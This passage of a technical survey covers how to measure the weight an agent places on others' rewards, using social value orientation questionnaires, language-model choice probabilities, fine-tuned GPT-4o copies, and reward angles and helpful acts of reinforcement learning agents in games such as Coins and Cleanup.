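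Murphy and colleagues gave the questionnaire twice, a week apart, to 46 people, and the two sets of angles correlated at 0.915. Larger samples gave lower correlations. In *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) followed 495 Dutch adults through six monthly rounds. Correlations between rounds ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. Among the 230 people who completed every round, the intra-class correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, was 0.78. The points were hypothetical, and the analysis excluded about 14% of responses as inconsistent.

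Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality*, followed 1,009 paid participants for four years, with 397 remaining at the end. The correlation between people's rank orders on the Slider Measure was 0.79 after a week, 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. Single games had lower correlations after four years: 0.45 for a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum as they like, and 0.29 for a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Slider Measure averages six choices, which evidently removes some of the noise in any one of them.

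Frei and colleagues also looked at single items. People were fairly stable in whether they considered the other person at all, with a four-year correlation of 0.55 for item 4, which sets altruism against competition. They were less stable in the degree, with correlations of 0.24 for item 3 (altruistic against prosocial splits) and 0.31 for item 2 (individualistic against competitive splits). Part of this gap may be an artefact, because almost everyone in the Dutch sample chose the same end of items 2 and 3, so their rank order on those items means little.

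The Triple Dominance Measure, another questionnaire, doesn't always put people in the same category as the Slider does. It has nine items with three options each, such as 480 points each for self and other, 540 for self and 280 for the other, or 480 for self and 80 for the other. It classifies anyone who picks the same type of option at least six times. Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, compared it with the Slider in 8,021 people from 31 countries and regions. The two measures agreed on 69.6% of the people both could classify (κ = 0.46, which corrects for chance agreement). The Triple Dominance Measure classified 13.7% as competitors, and the Slider classified 2.7%.

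Liu and colleagues point out that only items 1 and 2 of the Slider let a competitor answer differently from an individualist. If a perfect competitor changes only the answer to item 2, picking the middle option, the score moves from −16.3° to −11.8°, which counts as individualistic. For an exact maximiser, the Triple Dominance Measure changes category at λ = −0.3 and λ = 0.3, while the Slider does so at −0.43 and 0.41. An agent with λ = 0.35 is therefore prosocial on the Triple Dominance Measure and individualistic on the Slider.

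A trained network's parameters stay the same unless someone trains it further, so there is no need to measure its stability over months. The important test is whether its answers stay the same when the wording changes.

### Angles from a language model's probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so an experimenter can read off how likely each answer is without sampling many times. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, did this with the Slider for eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, with their reasoning modes switched off. The prompt lists the nine splits of an item and asks for a number from 1 to 9. The calculation then goes as follows:

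1. Take the model's probabilities for the nine numbers and rescale them to add up to 1.
2. For each of the 9⁶ = 531,441 possible sets of six answers, multiply the six probabilities.
3. Compute the Slider angle of each set and round it to a whole degree.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the sets that give the same angle.

The result is a distribution of angles for each model, which depended on the instructions and the order of the options. The angle was higher on average when experimenters asked the model to predict a participant's choice than when they asked it to choose as a participant. GPT-5.4 went from a self-interested angle when choosing to a prosocial one when predicting. Listing the nine options in reverse order lowered the angle on average, even though the splits were the same, but GPT-5.4's angle rose.

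A preference for options near the top of the list could produce such a shift. A model that always answered "1" would score 30° with the standard order and 15° with the reversed one, so its classification would change from prosocial to individualistic even though its answers did not depend on the payoffs. The Slider's check for circular preferences would catch this, because the model's answers would rank the individualist's split above the altruist's, the altruist's above the prosocial one, the prosocial one above the competitor's, and the competitor's above the individualist's. Murphy and colleagues found no circular preferences in 98% of their participants.

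All the models' mean angles fell between 8° and 37°, the most common human scores. This is weak evidence of human-like preferences, since random answers would also fall in that range.

Saponara and colleagues then tested whether the angle predicted behaviour in the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns either taking a growing pot or passing. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. Whoever takes it gets three quarters and leaves the rest to the partner. If nobody takes it by the sixth turn, both get nothing in one version and an equal share in the other. A player who passes on the first turn, expecting the partner to take the pot on the next, gives up 10 points and brings the partner 50, so it needs a λ of at least 0.2 to pass. By the fifth turn it needs at least 0.69. A player with λ = 0 who reasons backwards from the end takes the pot on the first turn.

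When the models received no further instructions, their play had no detectable connection with their Slider angles. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with the equal share. GPT-5.4, from the same developer, took the pot on every turn from the third on.

The researchers also asked each model to imitate human profiles. Each prompt stated six Slider answers from a real participant, the resulting angle and the matching label, and told the model to act accordingly. They repeated this for 56 profiles and weighted the results by how common each profile was. The higher the stated angle, the less often the models took the pot, except on the last turn of the version that ends in nothing. That exception makes sense because passing there would hurt both players. The average gap between the models' and people's probabilities of taking the pot shrank by 25% in that version and by 36% in the other. Even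 so, in the version that ends in nothing, a coin flip at every turn came closer to human play than six of the eight models did.

The conditioning experiment shows that these models can make choices that fit a described preference. It also makes their default answers harder to interpret, because a model that can play a selfish or generous participant on request may also be playing a role when none is specified, and small changes in the prompt may change that role.

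### Dictator games and neutral changes of prompt

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, measured this sensitivity with the dictator game. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction to divide a sum with another participant and ran each version ten times on eight models. The models, which included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were older than those in the Centipede experiment. They then varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a developer places before a user's message.

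Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. When models split it unequally, they mostly gave away more than half, and only the Qwen model tended to keep more. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, but the longer ones from DeepSeek's and Grok's products made the Gemini and GPT models more generous. The Gemini model also gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Both words name the same currency, so no weight on the other agent's reward could explain the difference.

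The DeepSeek and Claude models stayed close to an equal split almost throughout. This consistency is reassuring, but we can infer little about λ from it. In a dictator game, each unit the agent gives away leaves it with one unit less, so an agent with λ below 1 keeps everything, one with λ above 1 gives everything away, and one with λ = 1 finds all splits equally good. A model that always divides equally is therefore better described as following a rule of equal division than as having any particular λ.

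### Models trained on a known preference

For most language models, nobody knows the true weight placed on other agents' rewards. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, created an exception by training GPT-4o to have preferences they had specified in advance. For each of two preferences, they solved 400 sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, and trained a copy of the model to reproduce the reasoning and solutions. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked answers, and it does not assign credit among agents.

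The selfish copy learned to maximise its own expected payoff, so its intended λ is 0. The moral copy learned to maximise

(1 − κ) × (own payoff against the expected opponent) + κ × (own payoff if the opponent used the same strategy)

with κ = 0.5. The second term is Kantian: the agent asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Nothing in the formula refers to the other player's payoff, so κ is not a λ.

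The second player's choices are the clearest test because they already know what the first player did. The table shows how often each model cooperated after the first player cooperated, as a share of runs, in four of the six test games. The second column gives the λ that choice would require.

| Payoffs: lone defector, both cooperate, both defect, lone cooperator | λ needed | GPT-4o before training | Selfish copy | Moral copy |
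|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 1.29 | 90% | 0% | 32% |
| 90, 55, 20, 10 | 0.78 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | 0.45 | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | 0.33 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The selfish copy matched its intended preference perfectly here. It also never cooperated after a defection. Together, its second moves imply a λ below 0.1.

The moral copy shows that an observer who tests only replies to cooperation can mistake one preference for another. Its results in the table suggest a λ of around 1, as if it had learned to maximise the joint total. But after a defection it almost never cooperated, even in a game where a λ of 0.09 would have been enough, so no single λ fits both kinds of choice. Its drop to 32% in the first game has a Kantian explanation, because two players who exploit each other's cooperation, and who are equally likely to move first, average 50 points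 each, while mutual cooperation brings each only 45.

Other choices matched less well. As first player, the selfish copy cooperated every time, although its own stated expectations implied that defecting would give it a higher payoff. In the first game of the table, that choice and those expectations together imply a λ of at least 0.41. Lu and colleagues suspect that this behavior came from the training examples, many of which had cooperation as the first player's best move. The selfish copy also did poorly in games outside its training. In a trust game, one player gives the other money, which increases in the transfer, and the other can return part of it or keep it all. The selfish copy should always have kept it all, but it returned a share in 55% of runs. In an ultimatum game, it refused every offer that gave it 15 points and its partner 85, though refusing left each player with 10.

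Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function to all the answers. The function included κ and a guilt term, which is a penalty for ending up ahead of the other player. For the moral copy, they recovered a κ of 0.41, close to the intended 0.5, but also a guilt of 0.44 where the intended value was 0. For the selfish copy, they recovered a κ of 0.17 and a guilt of 0.22, where both should have been 0. Ignoring κ, an agent with a guilt of 0.22 acts as if λ were 0.28 whenever it is ahead. The original GPT-4o had a guilt of 0.61, so training had moved the model most of the way towards selfishness, but a measurement averaged over several games would still have shown some regard for others.

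The two copies also set prices for competing firms. When the prompt stressed competition, the selfish copy chose the price best for a selfish firm facing another selfish firm. When the prompt hinted at collusion, it charged more. The moral copy undercut the selfish price under the competitive prompt. A positive λ would have raised its price, because a higher price helps the rival. The Kantian term would have raised it too, because both firms earn more if both charge more. The preference these examples taught in one game did not carry over to pricing.

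### Whether the answers predict action

A language model's allocation choices may repeat what people have written about fairness and not predict what the model would do when something is at stake. Considerable evidence supports this objection. The original GPT-4o cooperated in at least 90% of runs whatever the payoffs, and Saponara and colleagues found no link between Slider angles and play. The Slider's items have also been public since 2011, so a model's training text may include them and their scoring.

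The missing link between Slider angle and cooperation is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems, because the link is weak in people too. When Murphy and colleagues had 100 people complete the Slider and then play one anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma for money, the correlation between angle and cooperation was only 0.239. A single choice is noisy, and in that game it also depends on what a player expects the partner to do. With only eight language models, a correlation of that size would be almost impossible to detect.

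Fine-tuning changed the choices in the intended direction, so they reflect more in the model than familiar phrases about fairness. Prompting GPT-4o to be selfish did not have this effect, and Lu and colleagues found that it kept cooperating at high rates. The selfish copy's second moves show that such choices can be useful when the game resembles the training, but its behaviour in the trust game shows that they quickly become less useful when the game differs. Experimenters should therefore rely on an allocation test only if the model's answers change with the payoffs, stay the same when only the wording changes, and agree with its moves in the setting they care about.

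### Agents that cannot read a questionnaire

A network that plays Coins takes an image as input and outputs a movement, so it can't answer a question about giving 85 points to one player and 15 to another. The obvious remedy is to build that choice into its environment, as researchers do with animals, which can't fill in a questionnaire either. Murphy and colleagues cite experiments on marmosets, small monkeys that give food to others, as evidence of social value orientation in another species.

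Coins already contains the material. Suppose a corridor forks, with a coin of the partner's colour right next to the agent on one side and a coin of its own colour k steps away on the other, and the agent can reach only one of them. The near coin is worth 1 − 2λ and the far one γᵏ. The agent should walk to the far coin if

λ ≥ (1 − γᵏ)/2.

With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.05 at 10 steps and 0.20 at 50 steps, so distance plays the part of the slider.

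The test works only if the policy understands the fork. Agents trained in an open room have never seen a corridor where taking one coin rules out another, and they may go to the nearest coin out of habit. The experimenter could train them on forks first, but that training needs its own reward signal, which would raise or lower λ. The test would then partly measure the weight the experimenter had just put in.

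## Reward angles and helpful acts in reinforcement learning agents

Researchers can also let the trained agents play the unmodified game and record how the rewards are divided. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) did this in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* with agents whose preferences they had set, so they could compare the intended preferences with the agents' behaviour.

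They describe a division of rewards by its reward angle:

observed angle = arctan(mean of the other agents' rewards / own reward).

An agent that earns as much as the others do on average has an angle of 45°. If it earns nothing while the others earn something, its angle is 90°, and if it alone earns anything, its angle is 0°. Each agent also has a target angle, and it learns to maximise

U_i = r_i − w × |target angle − observed angle|,

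where w sets the size of the penalty for missing the target.

### A target split is not an exchange rate

McKee and colleagues adopted a linear form, r_i cos θ + (others' mean) sin θ, for the Coins study in 2022. The angle in this form sets how many of its own points an agent would give up for a point to the others. In the 2020 form, the angle sets how points should be divided between the agent and the others. Suppose two agents earn 10 points each, and one can raise its partner's earnings to 20 without losing any of its own. Helping raises U_i under the linear form with θ = 45°. Under the 2020 form with a target of 45°, helping moves the observed angle to 63°, and the agent incurs a penalty for the extra 18°.

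The λ implied by a target therefore varies with the situation. Take two agents that earn x and y. While the first agent's observed angle is below its target, a small change in y matters to it as much as a change in x multiplied by

λ = w·x / (x² + y² − w·y),

with angles in radians. For a target of 90° and w = 0.2, λ is 0.11 when both agents earn 1 and only 0.01 when both earn 10. Once the observed angle passes the target, λ turns negative. A target of 0° doesn't mean λ = 0 either, because the agent pays a penalty whenever the others earn anything, which makes it mildly spiteful.

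So no condition in the 2020 study exactly matches joint credit, and no condition with a penalty exactly matches individual credit. Some populations with a mean target of 75° played in groups of five, for which joint credit corresponds to 76° in the linear form. The two angles are close only by coincidence, because that conversion doesn't hold for the penalty.

### Target and observed angles after training

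The 2020 experiments used two five-player games, each lasting 1,000 steps. In HarvestPatch, which is closely related to Commons Harvest, players earn 1 point per apple, and emptying a patch destroys it permanently. In Clean Up, spelled Cleanup in this study, a player has to leave the orchard to clean the river. Players in both games can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

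Each population had 30 agents, and the researchers drew five at random for every episode. After training, they picked one high-performing population per game, with a mean target of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, and recorded 100 episodes.

Agents with higher target angles also had higher observed angles. The slope of observed on target angle was 1.51 in HarvestPatch and 2.08 in Cleanup, so a target 10° higher went with an observed angle about 15° higher in HarvestPatch and 21° higher in Cleanup. Both fitted lines lay below the diagonal where observed and target angles are equal. McKee and colleagues conclude that the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets would suggest.

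Part of that shortfall is unavoidable. If no reward is negative, the agent that earns the most has an angle of at most 45°, since the others' mean can't exceed its own earnings. The highest possible average angle for five agents is 72°, which occurs when one agent earns everything and has an angle of 0° while the other four have angles of 90°. A population with a mean target of 75° therefore can't reach its targets, however generous its agents are.

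This early calibration of the reward angle against a known setting is encouraging, but it covers only one population per game, and about 95% of the targets in such a population lie between 60° and 90°. The lines can't be extended to selfish agents because they reach zero at targets well above 0°. A line with a slope of 1.51 that passes below 75° at a target of 75° reaches zero at a target of 25° or more, and one with the Cleanup slope reaches zero at 39° or more.

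The agents had also received reward during training for reaching a particular angle, so this is the most favourable case for the measure. Joint credit rewards only the total, so any two ways of dividing the same 100 apples are equally good. An agent trained with joint credit could therefore have an observed angle anywhere from 0° to 90°.

### Sparing apples and cleaning the river

McKee and colleagues also measured helpful acts directly, using an abstention score in HarvestPatch. The score is 1 if an agent never eats the last apple of a patch, and it falls towards 0 as the agent eats more of these last apples and eats them earlier. It rose by 0.0065 per degree of target angle, or about 0.2 between targets of 60° and 90°. Agents with higher targets also kept further away from other agents, with a slope of 0.005 per degree.

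In Cleanup, agents removed 1.68 more units of pollution per episode for each additional degree in their target, or about 17 more units for a target 10° higher. Agents with higher targets also left for the river earlier, while more apples were still in view (0.028 more per degree).

These measures are better than the angle in one respect, because an agent's cleaning score doesn't depend directly on who eats the apples. They still don't give a weight, since a selfish agent may have its own reasons to help. Suppose sparing the last apple of a patch lets k more apples grow later, and the five players share them equally. Ignoring the delay, the agent gives up 1 point, gets back k/5 and brings the others 4k/5 in total, so it should spare the apple if

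λ ≥ (5 − k)/(4k).

With k = 2 the threshold is 0.375, and with k = 5 it is zero. An agent alone in the patch gets all k apples, so it should spare the last one even at λ = 0 whenever k is above 1. Agents with high targets kept their distance from the others, so some of their restraint may have benefited them personally. A researcher would need to know how many apples each spared apple yields, and who eats them, to turn an abstention score into a bound on λ.

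### Why group returns are a poor gauge

The 2020 results show that groups of helpful agents do not always earn more, so a group's reward can be a very poor substitute for measuring individual acts. The equality score in the table is 1 if all agents receive the same positive reward and 0 if one agent receives everything.

| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch, collective return | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, collective return | Cleanup, equality |
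|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| all 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| all 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

In Cleanup, the 0° and 45° populations have nearly the same returns. This is not very surprising, because a 45° target means an even split of rewards, and five agents that earn almost nothing already have one. Cleaning the river would raise every agent's reward without bringing the split closer to the target.

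The 90° populations earned far more, but the reward went to a few agents. Most agents did the work and left the apples to these few, which collected them even though they had the same target. McKee and colleagues see this as a variant of the lazy-agent problem, in which some members of a team stop contributing because they receive the shared reward anyway. The penalty favours this division. If all five agents earn the same, each misses its 90° target by 45°, a total of 225°, whereas if one earns everything, the total is only 90° because the other four meet their targets.

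The mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned more than three times as much in Cleanup as the 90° populations, although their targets were less altruistic on average. The study attributes this to diversity. But it included no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the lower mean could also be responsible. At 45°, where uniform and mixed populations can be compared directly, the difference in returns was small in both games.

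Specialisation also occurs under ordinary joint credit. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in Cleanup, some on their own reward and others on the mean of both rewards. In all ten runs of each kind, one agent became the cleaner and the other a free rider that did almost no cleaning. In a harder version of the game, where the cleaning action failed half the time, joint credit raised the pair's reward per step from 0.12 to 0.18 but lowered the equality score from 0.34 to 0.06.

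For two agents, an equality score of 0.06 means that one receives 97% of the reward. The free rider then has an observed angle of 2° and the cleaner has one of 88°, although both learned from the same joint reward. A score of 0.34 corresponds to a split of 83% to 17%, so the cleaner in a pair trained on individual credit has an angle of about 78°. Ranking these four agents by angle would put the selfishly trained cleaner far above the free rider trained on joint reward.

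The same division of labour appears in larger groups. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), five agents played Cleanup, each with its own network and an added reward for the others' average success. They collected 1,530 apples, more than any other type of learner in the comparison. The poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. The richest agent ate a third of the apples, which gives it an angle of about 27°, while the poorest had an angle of 90°, even though both had the same training objective.

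Measures that favour an even distribution of returns don't solve the problem. In Commons Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues scored groups by the geometric mean of the agents' returns, which falls towards zero if any agent gets nothing. A control that ignored the other agents got the highest score.

### Why an observed angle is not a preference

Differences in skill alone can make reward angles misleading. Suppose the red player in Coins is selfish (λ = 0) but so clumsy that it collects only two coins in an episode, both red. The blue player weights red's reward as much as its own (λ = 1) and collects eight blue coins. Red ends with 2 points and blue with 8, so red's angle is 76° and blue's is 14°, which makes red appear more altruistic than blue.

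A competent red agent with the same preference collects six red coins and three blue ones, and blue again collects eight. Red has 9 points, blue has 8 − 6 = 2, and red's angle falls to 13°.

People who see an agent play can apparently distinguish its skill from its motives. In the Coins study, McKee and colleagues had 101 participants play with selfish and prosocial agents, some of which made random moves half the time. They rated the prosocial agents as much warmer and the agents without random moves as more competent. Participants could see which coins an agent went for, information that the reward angle discards.

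An agent's reward angle depends on its partner as much as on its skill. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained a purely selfish agent against a varied set of partners in a version of Chicken. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives none, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 2. The selfish agent learned to defect against cooperators and tended to cooperate with defectors, since 2 points are better than none. Its angle is 68° when it cooperates with a defector and 22° when it defects against a cooperator, although its λ is zero in both cases.

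The angle also depends on the scale of the rewards. Mohamed and colleagues ran Cleanup with two of the five agents receiving 2 points per apple instead of 1. These two ate about as many apples as the others. If all five eat exactly the same number, the two high-value agents each have an angle of 32° and the other three each have 56°, even though their behaviour doesn't differ.

Very small or negative rewards cause a different problem. In populations whose returns are close to zero, as in Cleanup at 0° and 45°, a single apple can change an agent's reward angle from 90° to 0°. An ordinary arctangent gives 45° whether two agents gain 5 points each or lose 5 each.

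Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, nevertheless treat an observed angle as the weight a person puts on another's payoff. They had 96 people play 3,456 short games in which one player steers a pedestrian and the other steers a vehicle towards the same crossing. At every moment, they computed each player's angle from how far both players had travelled, with an extra term for that player's current speed. The two angles added up to about 90° when the players coordinated smoothly, but their sum stayed below 90° before collisions.

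Without the speed term, the two angles would always add up to 90°, because one player's ratio is the reciprocal of the other's. The sum drops below 90° only when the two players together are moving faster than average. A sum below 90° is a useful warning of a collision, but a player may be going fast because the other has already slowed down. Who passed first also depended on the starting positions and speeds the experimenters assigned, and the vehicle went first more often from identical starts. The same person would therefore tend to get a higher angle as a pedestrian than as a driver.

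### Preferences set in training and preferences measured afterwards

Studies since 2020 have mostly used these angles and weights to produce varied or cooperative agents. They measure the agents' resulting behaviour, but they don't estimate the preference from it and compare that estimate with the preference they set.

Madhushani and colleagues used the linear form to train agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in two-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, in which players gather cooperative or uncooperative resources before they meet. Over 500 interactions, agents with higher angles carried a larger share of cooperative resources. In the five-player mushroom game, the researchers added an agent at 90°. Agents with low angles ate more of the mushrooms that reward only the eater, and even some that slightly reduce the eater's reward and destroy other mushrooms. Agents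 with high angles ate more of the mushrooms that benefit the other players.

The two-player games could have supported a rough estimate of λ. For two agents, the angles −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° correspond to λ = −0.27, 0, 1.73 and 3.73. Cooperating with a cooperator requires a λ of at least 2/3 in the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, which separates the selfish agent from the one at 60°, and at least 2 in its version of Chicken, which separates 60° from 75°. No one-shot threshold in the three games lies between −0.27 and 0, so an agent that maximised U_i exactly would play the same way at −15° as at 0°.

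The work by Wei and colleagues appeared on a preprint server in July 2026, but it carries a 2022 conference notice and belongs with the earlier studies. It combines altruism with fairness in the utility

u = (α × R_self^ρ + (1 − α) × R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where R stands for an agent's return, α sets how selfish the agent is, and a lower ρ makes it care more about equality. With ρ = 1 this is the linear form with λ = (1 − α)/α. The agents in the harder version of Cleanup had α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, which gives λ = 2.33 when both agents earn the same. λ rises to 7.1 if the other agent earns a quarter as much and falls to 0.77 if it earns four times as much. In nine of ten runs, both agents cleaned.

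Wei and colleagues set α and ρ in advance, then measured rewards and the division of labour. They did not estimate either number from these outcomes, and their results suggest that estimating α this way would be difficult. As they lowered α from 0.9, the agents cleaned more and shared the work more evenly, but at very low values the division of labour became lopsided again. An uneven division could therefore come from either very selfish or very selfless agents.

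Mohamed and colleagues also choose the preferences and report the outcomes. Their agents never see one another's rewards, so each learns to predict its own reward and estimates the others' rewards by applying that prediction to what it sees them do. In one variant, this estimate changes only the score that multiplies each action in the policy update, and the reward function contains only the agent's own reward. These agents still learned to clean the river, but someone who inspected only their reward function would conclude that they had trained on individual credit.

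## Changing another agent's reward and observing the policy

Reward angles and cleaning scores describe what agents do in the game as it stands, and two agents can behave identically there for different reasons. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with two agents in a T-shaped maze, where a pill at the end of one arm gives a reward and the floor is either sand or grass. Agent A trained only in mazes where sand went with a pill on the left and grass with a pill on the right. Agent B trained in all four combinations. In mazes like A's, both agents went left 99.6% of the time when the pill was on the left. When the researchers placed the pill independently of the floor, agent B still went left 99.6% of the time when the pill was there, but agent A did so only 53.6% of the time because it had learned to follow the floor.

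Coins has the same weakness, because a coin's colour always determines whether taking it harms the partner. A policy that avoids the partner's colour therefore looks exactly like one that avoids harm. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change only the partner's reward. The experimenter can show the policy different payoffs, change what a language model believes about the payoffs, or change the reward and train the policy further.

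Changing the reward function and rerunning the frozen policy usually doesn't change its behavior. The action probabilities stay exactly the same whether λ is 1, 0 or −1, as with the Coins policy that can't see the payoff rules. A policy can react to the change only if its input includes the payoffs or the rewards it has just earned.

### Choices with visible payoffs

Suppose a policy sees two options, A and B, and the payoffs each would bring to itself and to another agent. Write Δs for its own payoff under A minus its own payoff under B, and Δo for the same difference in the other agent's payoff. Under soft choice, the probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × (own payoff + λ × other's payoff)). Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B and taking the logarithm gives

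log( P(A) / P(B) ) = β × (Δs + λ × Δo) = β × Δs + βλ × Δo.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A, which is 0 when the two options are equally likely. The experimenter varies Δs and Δo over many menus and fits a linear regression to the log-odds. The slope on the agent's own payoff estimates β and the slope on the other agent's payoff estimates βλ, so

λ = (slope on the other's payoff) / (slope on own payoff).

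If the slopes are 2.0 and 0.5, λ is 0.5/2.0 = 0.25. An agent with these slopes would choose as follows:

| Own payoff difference (Δs) | Other's payoff difference (Δo) | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 50% |

In the last row, the agent is indifferent between keeping 1 point and giving the other agent 4, which is the same exchange rate of 1/4. An agent with the same weight that makes many more mistakes might have slopes of 0.4 and 0.1. The ratio is still 0.25, so the extra mistakes don't make the agent appear more selfish or generous.

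The two payoffs have to vary independently for an experimenter to estimate their slopes separately. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes a set of two-option dictator games from the economists Charness and Rabin. In one game, the first option gives one player 400 and the other 600, and the second gives them 700 and 300. One player's gain equals the other's loss, so Δo = −Δs and the log-odds become β(1 − λ) × Δs. A slope of 1.5 could then come from an agent with β = 2 and λ = 0.25 or from a selfish agent with β = 1.5. The economists' six variations have different payoffs, which is the kind of variation the experimenter needs.

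A zero slope on the other agent's payoff can mean two things, so the slope on the agent's own payoff is needed to check that the test works. If the slope on its own payoff is clearly positive, λ is close to 0 in these menus. If that slope is also zero, the policy isn't using the payoffs at all, and the ratio of the slopes is undefined. A positive slope on the other agent's payoff counts as regard only if the agent can't expect anything in return.

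This estimator suits language models unusually well. A model gives each possible next token a score, the logit, and picks each token with probability proportional to exp(logit/temperature), where temperature controls randomness. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this rule is exactly the soft-choice model economists use for human decisions. If the answer is a single token, the log-odds of "A" against "B" are the gap between their logits divided by the temperature. Anyone with access to the model's weights can read this gap from one run, while users of a closed model have to estimate it from repeated answers. Temperature divides both slopes, so it cancels out of λ. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the logits for its final answer depend on that particular reasoning, so the experimenter has to sample many complete answers.

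Buchanan and Foster used the method to estimate attitudes to risk in twelve models, which chose between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently, but the strength of their preferences changed with the presentation. Moving an investment to another position, or adding a third that was plainly worse than one already offered, could change how much a model valued an investment. This is a concern for estimating λ because λ is a ratio of two preference strengths.

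Some of these effects cancel. A fixed preference for the first position adds a constant to the log-odds, which the experimenter can remove by swapping the order. A wording that halves all the logit gaps leaves λ unchanged if both slopes come from menus with that wording. If only the slope on the other's payoff comes from that wording, a λ of 0.25 becomes 0.125.

Occasional random answers distort the estimate more, and a simple regression doesn't correct for them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) therefore models a lapse rate, which is the share of choices that the agent makes without regard to value. Suppose the agent with β = 2 and λ = 0.25 chooses at random 10% of the time. Its probability of choosing A then can't exceed 95%, so the log-odds can't exceed 2.9. A difference of 3 points in its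 own payoff would move the log-odds by 6 if there were no lapses, but now moves them by only 2.9. The same difference in the other's payoff moves them by 1.3 instead of 1.5. The ratio of the two apparent slopes is 0.45, almost twice the true λ. The experimenter can reduce the error by using smaller payoff differences or by estimating the lapse rate together with the slopes.

Abels and colleagues also vary payoffs inside games. They ran Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B through 500 scenarios in each of three games, with a scripted partner whose rule the prompt disclosed. In their public goods game, a contributed token returns m_int to the contributor and m_ext to the partner. They also multiply the players' earnings by different factors, so that with equal basic earnings the model receives R times as much as its partner. If the partner's contributions are fixed, a model that cares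 only about the two payoffs should contribute when

λ ≥ R × (1 − m_int) / m_ext.

With m_int = 0.5 and m_ext = 1, the threshold is 0.25 at R = 0.5, 0.5 at R = 1 and 1 at R = 2. Changing R therefore changes the threshold for helping without changing the rules of the game.

Abels and colleagues gave the same models fifteen choice questionnaires, including allocation tasks like the Slider's, and estimated preferences from the answers. These preferences did not consistently predict the models' choices in the games, whereas a model of behaviour fitted in one game kept some predictive value in the others. A λ estimated from isolated menus may be accurate for menus and still be wrong for the setting that matters, which is a reason to measure it in that setting.

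### Concern that depends on who is ahead

An agent that dislikes inequality has no single λ. The standard formula, as *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) sets it out, combines the guilt penalty for each point by which the agent is ahead with a second penalty, envy, for each point by which it is behind. Collecting the terms gives

- when behind: U = (1 + envy) × own − envy × other's
- when ahead: U = (1 − guilt) × own + guilt × other's.

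The weight λ on the other agent is therefore −envy/(1 + envy) when the agent is behind and guilt/(1 − guilt) when it is ahead. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) cites typical human estimates of 0.6 to 1.0 for envy and 0.2 to 0.3 for guilt. At the low end of both ranges, λ is −0.375 when behind and 0.25 when ahead.

To detect this, the experimenter fits the slopes separately in menus where the agent is ahead under both options and menus where it is behind under both. Take an agent with envy of 0.6, guilt of 0.2 and β = 2.5. When it is ahead, its slopes are 2.0 and 0.5, the same as those of the agent in the table above. When it is behind, they are 4.0 and −1.5. An experimenter who used only the first kind of menu would report a λ of 0.25. Fitting a single line to equal numbers of both kinds would give average slopes of about 3.0 and −0.5, and the agent would appear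 mildly spiteful, with a λ of −0.17. Neither estimate correctly describes how the agent behaves when it is behind.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) found the same ambiguity in models of human choices. Guilt, or aversion to being ahead, could produce the same kind of choices as strong altruism. The paper suggests that guilt may be better understood as conditional altruism, a willingness to raise others to one's own level but no further. Only choices in which helping would put the other agent ahead can distinguish guilt from strong altruism.

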